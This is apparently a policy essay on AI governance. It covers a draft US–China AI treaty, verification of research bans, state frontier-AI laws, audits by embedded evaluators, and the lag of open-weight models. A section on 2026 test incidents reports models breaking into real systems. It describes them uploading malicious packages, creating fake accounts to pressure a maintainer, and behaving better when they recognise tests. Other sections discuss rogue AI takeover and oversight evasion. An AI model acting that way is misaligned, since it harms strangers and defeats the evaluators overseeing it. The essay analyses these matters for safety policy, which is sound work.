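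Nobody has built the neutral data centre. It would hold some of both sides' most valuable secrets, and Harack and colleagues know of no public and reliable solution to its security problems. Each side might insist on being able to wipe or destroy the computers' memory at any moment. In 2026 Barnett still described chip monitoring as early work that had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations before it could withstand attacks by a state. Barnett and Scher both helped write the draft treaty, and Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report with Harack and colleagues, so agreement among these experts is weaker evidence than it may seem.

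What inspectors can learn and prevent also depends on when they check. Before training, they can examine the plan and refuse to unlock the chips. During training, they can look for dangerous abilities as they emerge, but only with quick, automated tests. After training, they have the most information, but by then a forbidden model may already exist.

### Inspecting people and organisations

People who work at a secret data centre can report it even if no monitoring equipment is connected to it. The draft would protect whistleblowers from punishment and offer asylum to them and their families. A secret project needs electricians and cooling engineers as well as researchers, and any of them might be frightened enough to talk. The United States and China would also continue to spy on each other, and each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites.

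If this produced credible evidence about a site, the council could order a challenge inspection. The country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles that left it. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

Whistleblower channels and espionage need no new technology. The weak point is political, because the council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus. As long as the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

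### Controlled and banned research

A compute cap would soon stop limiting AI capabilities if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same compute. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on distributed training, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this research and classify the rest as controlled, which means it could continue under supervision. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

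In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could verify a ban on some AI research, but leaves open what they should ban. Such research can leave little physical evidence. About half of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 came from experiments that needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, which is half the size at which a cluster must be registered. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked.

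Scher estimates that between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, which is also a manageable number. Most of them would probably obey a law that threatened them with prison. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

The closest supervision would fall on high-risk organisations, which either do permitted work that resembles banned research or have the skills and resources to do banned research. OpenAI and Anthropic would both qualify. They could continue to sell access to existing models but not develop better ones. Scher lists 28 methods for checking on such organisations and for finding secret projects, and nearly all have some precedent:

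| Method | Precedent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for whistleblowers | The US financial regulator has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010 | Somebody inside has to come forward |
| Auditors who work inside the organisation | Inspectors have been stationed at every US nuclear plant since 1978 | They see only declared organisations |
| AI that reviews all code for banned methods | Companies already use AI to look for bugs | The organisation may withhold code or fool the reviewer |
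| Advance approval of research plans | Hospitals need approval for studies on patients | Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead |
| Signed statements from several employees | Chief executives must certify their companies' accounts | A determined cheat would sign |
| Lie detectors | The CIA tests its staff | Scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable |

One of the most useful verification methods combines the research ban with the chip controls. Inspectors would review every large training run for undeclared techniques. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it could not use that algorithm on a large, monitored cluster without revealing itself.

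That check fails if the team also has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Tests of finished models could reveal an unexplained improvement, but only if inspectors can get hold of the model. Such a result would be a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. Scher is still unsure how well governments could verify a research ban.

### When AI systems do the research

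Most of these methods rely on people doing the research. A secret project then needs experts, who may leave, talk, or attract attention by moving to the same town. If AI systems can do the work, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and it can add researchers by making more copies. Small models that run on ordinary computers would be especially hard to find.

AI systems that do research would be easier to supervise than human scientists in one respect, because people object strongly to recording everything a scientist types but much less to recording everything an AI system writes. Data centre operators could scan the work of their AI systems for banned research, much as companies already scan for attempts to design weapons. They could also run only models from an approved list.

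Both methods need to cover almost every relevant chip, because a model can run on so few. The scanner can also miss research that a user or an AI system has disguised. An approved list resembles the locks that film and music companies put on digital files, and those locks have a poor record. Governments could instead try to keep models from becoming good at research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data, but this would also make them worse at ordinary programming.

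Harack and colleagues explain that rules on inference are generally harder to verify than rules on training, because inspectors would need access to far more private information and even a small amount of use can do harm. Most ways of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer also take many times longer than producing the answer.

The 2025 draft mostly avoids this problem by letting existing models run. Scher and colleagues allowed this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. METR's estimate that AI has greatly sped up progress at Anthropic makes that assumption hard to maintain. A government that signed the treaty today would probably have to monitor inference from the start.

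### Developments that would be hard to reverse

Barnett identifies fifteen developments that would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new approaches that need far less compute or gain much from longer inference; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of a model that can survive and spread without people |
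| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; advances in distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Better algorithms are almost impossible to reverse because people can't be made to forget an idea. A dangerous model is similarly hard to undo once it exists, because a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train it but only a few to run it. Controls on large clusters would then no longer be enough.

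The developer could offer to delete the model, but nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Training creates many copies because developers spread the weights over many chips and regularly save intermediate versions. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a pocketbook. Even a complete and accurate log would not prove that no copy remains, since an attacker can sometimes reconstruct weights from physical signals, such as a chip's power use. The developer has the best access to the chips and may have the strongest reason to keep a copy. Barnett therefore concludes that governments should stop such models from being trained.

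Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes weaker systems that could substantially help to develop one, or that somebody could modify to do so. If METR's estimate is right, some existing models may already meet this definition, and governments would have lost the easier option of controlling training alone.

The classification rests on Barnett's judgement, and something "reversible" can still be hard to reverse. China or the United States could drop a refusal to accept inspections in a day, but there would be no treaty until it did. Barnett also concedes that nobody can say exactly where the points of no return are, and recommends that governments act early. A government that doubts the danger could reply that the same uncertainty might justify almost any restriction at any time.

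Barnett's immediate proposals are easier to accept, because they would preserve the option of a treaty without committing anyone to one. Governments would track chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware, and keep advanced chip manufacturing in a few countries. They would also pay for research on monitoring and require companies to report what their models can do.

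### Intrusion and cost

The full treaty would put foreign inspectors in private data centres, keep lists of researchers and make it a crime to publish some kinds of mathematics. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also point out that governments already supervise some industries closely. American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras in nuclear facilities worldwide.

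Those inspectors check meat and uranium. A closer precedent for restricting what scientists write is an American law of 1946 that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The law is still in force, but no court has made a final ruling on whether it violates the right to free speech. The government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

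The treaty would also require large sacrifices. Scher and colleagues expect losses for industry and investors, and acknowledge that the world would go without useful AI systems and that the United States would give up its lead. Continued use of existing models would offset some of this, but their main argument is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifices. A reader who accepts that figure will probably accept the conclusion, but someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller would want a treaty that demanded much less, or no treaty at all.

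### Whether the great powers would agree

The United States and China would each have to let a rival examine some of its most valuable technology. Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, answers this objection by pointing to the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do. Under the START treaty of 1991, each side had to retire more than 4,000 warheads and share almost all the data from its missile tests, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could keep watch outside a former missile factory for thirteen years, weighing large vehicles that left and X-raying some of them.

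These examples show that hostile governments can accept intrusive inspections. But the inspectors at the factory gate were not allowed inside, and AI inspectors would have to check code and data. START also left each side with thousands of warheads, enough to deter the other if it cheated. A country that obeyed the AI treaty while its rival secretly built a superintelligence might have no deterrent at all. Even successful treaties can end. The United States left the intermediate-range treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb.

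To make leaving difficult, the draft would require a country to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its registered clusters before withdrawing. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could also move some of their chips to neutral countries, a few at a time, so that each would lose hardware if it left.

If a country broke the rules, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Such threats might stop a small state, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Barnett argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own developers would also be frightened enough to act against others. That may be true, but a leader who did not share their fear would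 see such action only as an attack.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all of this at once, and describe a possible path that begins with a joint declaration and limited information sharing. The two countries would then warn each other before large training runs, and only later accept caps and inspections. Arms control has often developed this way, and the early steps would need little new technology. But AI companies would keep improving their algorithms and training stronger models in the meantime, and Barnett considers both almost impossible to reverse.

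## State laws that oversee only the largest developers, and the argument for leaving out weaker systems

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models without waiting for a treaty. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. These laws require the largest developers to report on how they manage risk, but they require little or nothing of anyone else and do not forbid particular designs.

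### Whom the laws cover

California's law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, according to BillTrack50's summary of the law.

The compute threshold is ten times the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. It is about two and a half times the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B and about thirty times the compute that DeepSeek-V3 took. Four imaginary developers show how the two thresholds work together:

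| Developer | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | All duties |
| Start-up with rich investors | 2 × 10^26 | $30 million | Lighter duties, with no published safety framework |
| Supermarket chain | 5 × 10^25 | $80 billion | No duties |
| Small laboratory that trains on a stronger model's answers | 10^24 | $5 million | No duties |

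New York's legislature first passed a bill with a different second threshold, which covered models that had used more than $100 million in computing power. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version covers the same models as California's law. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, reports that the governor weakened the developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. The act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, so it can cover developers based elsewhere.

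The Illinois law resembles the other two and also applies to large frontier developers. Its main addition is a requirement for audits.

### What developers have to do

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), treats harm as catastrophic only if the model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A household assistant that emptied one family's bank account would fall far below both thresholds.

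Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report on each new model. The report must include the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Large developers must add the results of their risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days.

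New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), the office may write further rules, so the duties could grow without another vote in the legislature.

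An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give a very young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law left the requirement out. Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

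The main weakness of the California law is that each company writes its own framework, so a company that writes a vague one can easily comply with it. The law also gives officials no power to block a model for being dangerous. Like the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill, its compute threshold exempts any model trained with slightly less compute, however capable.

The laws may also be short-lived, because Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would override much state law. For this reason, the blogger thezvi doubts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would be clearly better than passing nothing.

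### Why smaller developers are exempt

Anthropic gave the most direct reason for exempting smaller developers when it proposed its own transparency law in July 2025. MPost's *Anthropic Unveils AI Transparency Framework Focused On Public Safety* (2025) reports the company's view that start-ups and smaller developers should not carry the same burden because they are less likely to build models that pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or nearly $1 billion in research and capital spending. In the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the care expected of developers is similarly "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

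Another reason for leaving out weaker systems is that lawmakers still lack evidence. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with transparency to gather evidence for later rules. That is a sensible way to begin, but the evidence will be mainly about the companies that have to report. If a weaker model turned out to be dangerous, the state might learn of it from news coverage instead of a developer's report.

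Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue for regulating companies instead of models. Like Osogami, they think that training compute misses much of the ability a model gains from inference. Many of the risks also depend on how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its models' weights or what it lets an unreleased model do on its own computers. A regulator would therefore supervise the whole company, much as bank supervisors oversee banks. They favour a trigger based on spending on AI research and development, which would spare universities and small firms.

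The Hugging Face break-in supports their second point, since OpenAI's models were still in internal testing. Spending is also a better trigger than revenue because it would cover the start-up in the table. But company-level supervision works less well once a developer releases an open-weight model.

None of these reasons depends on strong AI systems protecting people from weaker ones. A legislator can exempt start-ups because inspectors are scarce and the big companies are more dangerous, and then regulate the start-ups later. The frontier-sufficiency argument does depend on that protection, which would leave little reason to worry about the exemption.

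### The four premises

In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The greatest danger comes from the strongest AI systems.
2. People can audit those systems and make them safe.
3. The strongest systems stay well ahead of the rest.
4. People can use them to contain whatever the rest do.

If all four are true, weaker unverified systems are a less pressing concern, though they could still do harm.

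Suppose a criminal downloads an unaudited model and uses it to drain bank accounts. The first premise implies that the model can steal money but not overthrow the government. The bank has a stronger model watching its payments, and the second premise implies that the bank can trust that model. The third implies that the criminal cannot get an equally strong model next month. The fourth requires that the bank has installed the stronger model, that the model recognises the theft, and that the bank can stop the payment in time.

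The third premise depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up. The first and fourth may hold in some fields and fail in others, because a software company can repair a flaw in an afternoon, but nobody can repair the human immune system that quickly. The second premise matters to all the others, since a bank that relies on an untrustworthy model gives a more capable system the chance to steal from it.

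### Strategy stealing

The closest earlier version of this argument comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. His *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes a world in which AI systems with aims of their own control 1% of all resources and people control the other 99%. Suppose the people form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If each group can copy any strategy the AI systems might use, and carry it out equally well, then by symmetry the AI systems and each group should end up with about 1% of the influence over the future. The AI systems would gain no advantage from having different aims, and people would keep their 99%.

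The assumption is that for any strategy available to the rogue systems, a group of people with similar resources has one that works about as well. The people need capable and trustworthy AI systems to carry out their strategy, so the argument again depends on the second premise.

Christiano also discusses how the assumption could fail. Making an AI system trustworthy may be so expensive or difficult that careful people fall behind careless ones. People are also more fragile than software, so a rogue system could release a pathogen without endangering itself, a strategy no human group can copy safely. People can also be manipulated, and they may give in to threats because they care about staying alive as well as about influence.

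These exceptions are serious because a rogue system does not need a large share of resources to exploit them. It could, for example, make a dangerous pathogen while controlling very little. Strategy stealing is therefore most convincing for slow contests over money, territory or political influence, and least convincing for sudden attacks on human bodies.

### Outweighing a hostile system

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak reaches a related conclusion in the Windows on Theory post *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He thinks humanity could survive even a superintelligence with hostile aims, because the damage it could do would depend on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea. Its more than 50 nuclear bombs might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today the country is poor and isolated.

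Barak treats intelligence, as a deliberate simplification, as something people can measure in units of computing power. Attackers use some of it, defenders use some, and the rest goes on ordinary business. Suppose each unit of attack takes *k* units of defence to stop. Defenders then stay on top as long as

D > k × A

where D and A are the defenders' and attackers' computing power. With 90 units against 10, defence holds until *k* reaches 9. Barak accepts that AI may help attackers more than defenders, which would raise *k*, but argues that the advantage cannot be infinite. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately hard, so a single attack that kills a thousand people takes more effort than many small ones that kill as many in total. And if defenders have the stronger systems, they should discover dangerous technologies first and have time to prepare.

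This gives the frontier-sufficiency argument a numerical target, although nobody has measured *k*, and *k* probably differs enormously between fraud and biological weapons. Barak also says that a hostile superintelligence could still cause massive harm.

A more ambitious version of the argument would use frontier systems for safety research. They could look for flaws in other models, design better tests and help make their successors trustworthy, so that protection improved along with capability. Barak supports using AI for this research but doubts that it can be finished before companies release powerful agents, because they will get expert AI researchers at about the same time. Barak would instead reserve a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power for safety throughout. But a company under competitive pressure may prefer to use that share for its next model.

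### When many people own powerful systems

Some writers on AI safety fear a world that Barak finds reassuring, in which many actors have powerful AI. They grant that developers may learn to build systems that do exactly what their owners want. But once such systems spread, the outcome depends on the owners, whom an audit of the systems does not examine.

If a powerful system can improve itself in secret, or design a weapon that no defence can stop in time, one reckless owner would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even peaceful owners might feel pressure to strike first, because each would know that the others could. If each owner had, for illustration, an independent 1% chance of starting a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 10% with ten owners and 63% with a hundred. Other probabilities would give different totals, but the risk would still rise with the number of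 owners if defence fails.

Barak's inequality adds up everyone's power, while the opposing argument is about the worst owner. Barak is right if defenders can reliably concentrate their strength on an attacker in time. Otherwise, having most of the world's computing power will do little to protect them.

People who make the opposing argument usually conclude that only a few actors should hold the strongest systems, and that those actors might have to stop others from building them. That would keep the third premise true by force. It would also give those few actors enormous power, which would make it even more important to check both them and their systems. The argument applies much less to weak systems that stay weak, because it is about powerful systems in many hands.

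### Auditable, audited and found safe

The second premise is the one that current audits can test most directly. It combines three conditions that people often run together.

A system is auditable if an auditor with enough access could gather good evidence about its safety. This depends partly on the design, since an auditor learns less from a model that reasons in hidden states. The system is audited once someone has examined it for particular risks during a particular period. It is found safe only if the auditor concludes, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The frontier-sufficiency argument holds only if auditors have found the frontier systems safe and were right.

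In May 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

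In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, while the private version said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

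This case supports auditing, because METR found a poor survey and an overconfident public statement, problems an outsider could not easily have found. It also shows that "audited" can mean anything from the auditor finding no problems to the auditor agreeing with the company for reasons the company did not give.

### What evaluators may see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models a company uses internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as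 employees.

Anthropic announced an arrangement close to this on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. The METR employees may not see customer data or legally privileged information, and normally may not see details of model architecture.

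OpenAI followed in November with four narrower agreements. The two companies' arrangements include the following:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Architecture is normally off limits |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
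| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | OpenAI chooses which staff may talk to the evaluators |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR had proposed a much broader survey |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Training runs, by studying the models' internal workings | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

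Apollo has a team of six for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant them more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but finds they fall well short of that promise. In particular, none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired complained that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They know what an evaluator would need to ask for, though they may also have a grievance.

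### Who can redact

Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information from its evaluators. Apollo's agreement rules out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

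These terms are better than the companies first wanted. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval of whole reports. The companies' worry about trade secrets was real and is an example of the transparency-security tradeoff that Harack and colleagues describe.

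An earlier METR project, separate from the embedded team, shows how much evidence redaction can keep from readers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

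The missing evidence matters because the published estimates vary. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR's main measure gives 1.9 times the earlier pace, but the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Readers must largely trust METR's judgement about which figure is more accurate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could show other developers how to go faster. His reason is respectable, and it would apply to many of the most important findings an auditor could make.

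Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although a bank cannot choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may see. METR took no payment for its November assessment, which helps its independence, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to return. Compulsory audits would reduce that dependence if the law also gave auditors a right to the evidence.

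### The test incidents of 2026

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Within months, models from all four companies had broken into real computer systems during tests.

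Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, not knowing that a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models came across evidence that the environment was real, but discounted it and continued recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

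It nevertheless judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had not acted as their developer intended. According to a critic whose list of complaints thezvi reproduces, Anthropic had earlier told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Both descriptions are partly right, since the models could not have reached anyone without the error, but a more careful model would have stopped despite it.

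A worse case occurred in July, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute then replayed the scenario, as it describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. An auditor who relied on the model's answers about right and wrong could therefore have judged it far too favourably.

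Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The replays alone can't show whether the models' behaviour really improved or whether they had partly learnt to recognise the test, as Cohen and colleagues warned capable agents would.

These incidents show that months of serious outside attention had not stopped frontier systems from attacking strangers. METR's judgements could still have been right, because it was mostly assessing catastrophic risk, the incidents were not catastrophes, and some of the models involved were newer than the ones it had examined. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

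### How far a clean result can go

Auditors can miss rare behaviour even if a model never detects that it is being tested. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. Auditors who observe 10,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will cause serious harm about ten times a day.

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, auditors would need to run about 300,000 tasks without a failure. This calculation assumes that the tasks resemble those customers will set and that the agent behaves the same way during testing as it does in use. More computing power can let auditors run more tasks, but it can't make those assumptions true.

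Access to the company helps here because an embedded evaluator can look at what an agent has done in millions of real tasks, find out whether training rewarded cheating, and check whether the monitors cover every place the agent runs. Apollo plans to examine OpenAI's models this way, asking whether training encouraged them to undermine their developers, whether they have tried to do so during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If the findings on all three points agree, they will be much stronger evidence than a clean score on a final test.

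An audit applies only to particular models over a particular period. If a company releases a new model every few months, the next one may come out before a four-month audit is finished, and a household assistant that an auditor approved in March may be running on a different model by June. Illinois's yearly audits will have the same problem, so the public will probably learn more from them about whether a company has sound procedures than about whether its latest model is safe.

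## Open-weight models and how long weaker systems stay weak

The frontier-sufficiency argument assumes that the strongest AI systems stay well ahead of the rest. Open-weight models challenge this assumption most, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy or make users keep the safeguards. In 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release their weights.

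A model is relatively weak if much better ones exist, and absolutely weak if it cannot do serious harm. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is relatively weak but not absolutely weak. According to *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it was the best open-weight model at hacking in October 2026 and performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The same month, Epoch's researchers reported that it had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

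The policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that regulators who care about the frontier can watch the few largest projects. If they care about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, they have to watch more people every year as that capability becomes cheaper.

### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests, called benchmarks, into a single score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average. This rule is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as level if it comes out ahead in just 5% of recalculations with randomly resampled test results. If its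 estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Five months earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5, so under the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open-weight model appeared.

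The difference in scores gives another estimate. The best closed models were 8 points ahead on average. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Hacking is more relevant here than most skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests the institute ran on two Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026. The tests included 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

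| Test | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Epoch's general score, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI's short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack, mid-2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch's furniture-assembly test of visual reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch's hacking score, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

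It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, and that gap had narrowed by mid-2026. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag had grown slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out how it was done and close the gap, so the lag rises and falls around its average. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, which include many of the best open-weight ones, had trailed American models by anywhere from 4 to 14 months since 2023.

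Several models came out after Epoch's October estimate. The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in late October, and Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. These figures do not show how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because that would require knowing when a closed model first passed 65% of the tasks.

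### What the benchmarks hide

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. The leading companies also keep some of their most capable models unreleased, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

A developer can also choose tests that flatter its model. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

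Open-weight models can also be only a few months behind and still be much weaker, if the frontier has just jumped. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51 on an index where Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. AISI similarly warns that the short lag it found does not show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

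AISI did not try as hard as a determined attacker would to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so its tests may understate what they can do. But its simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so a model that succeeds there could still fail against a well-protected company.

### How capability reaches weaker developers

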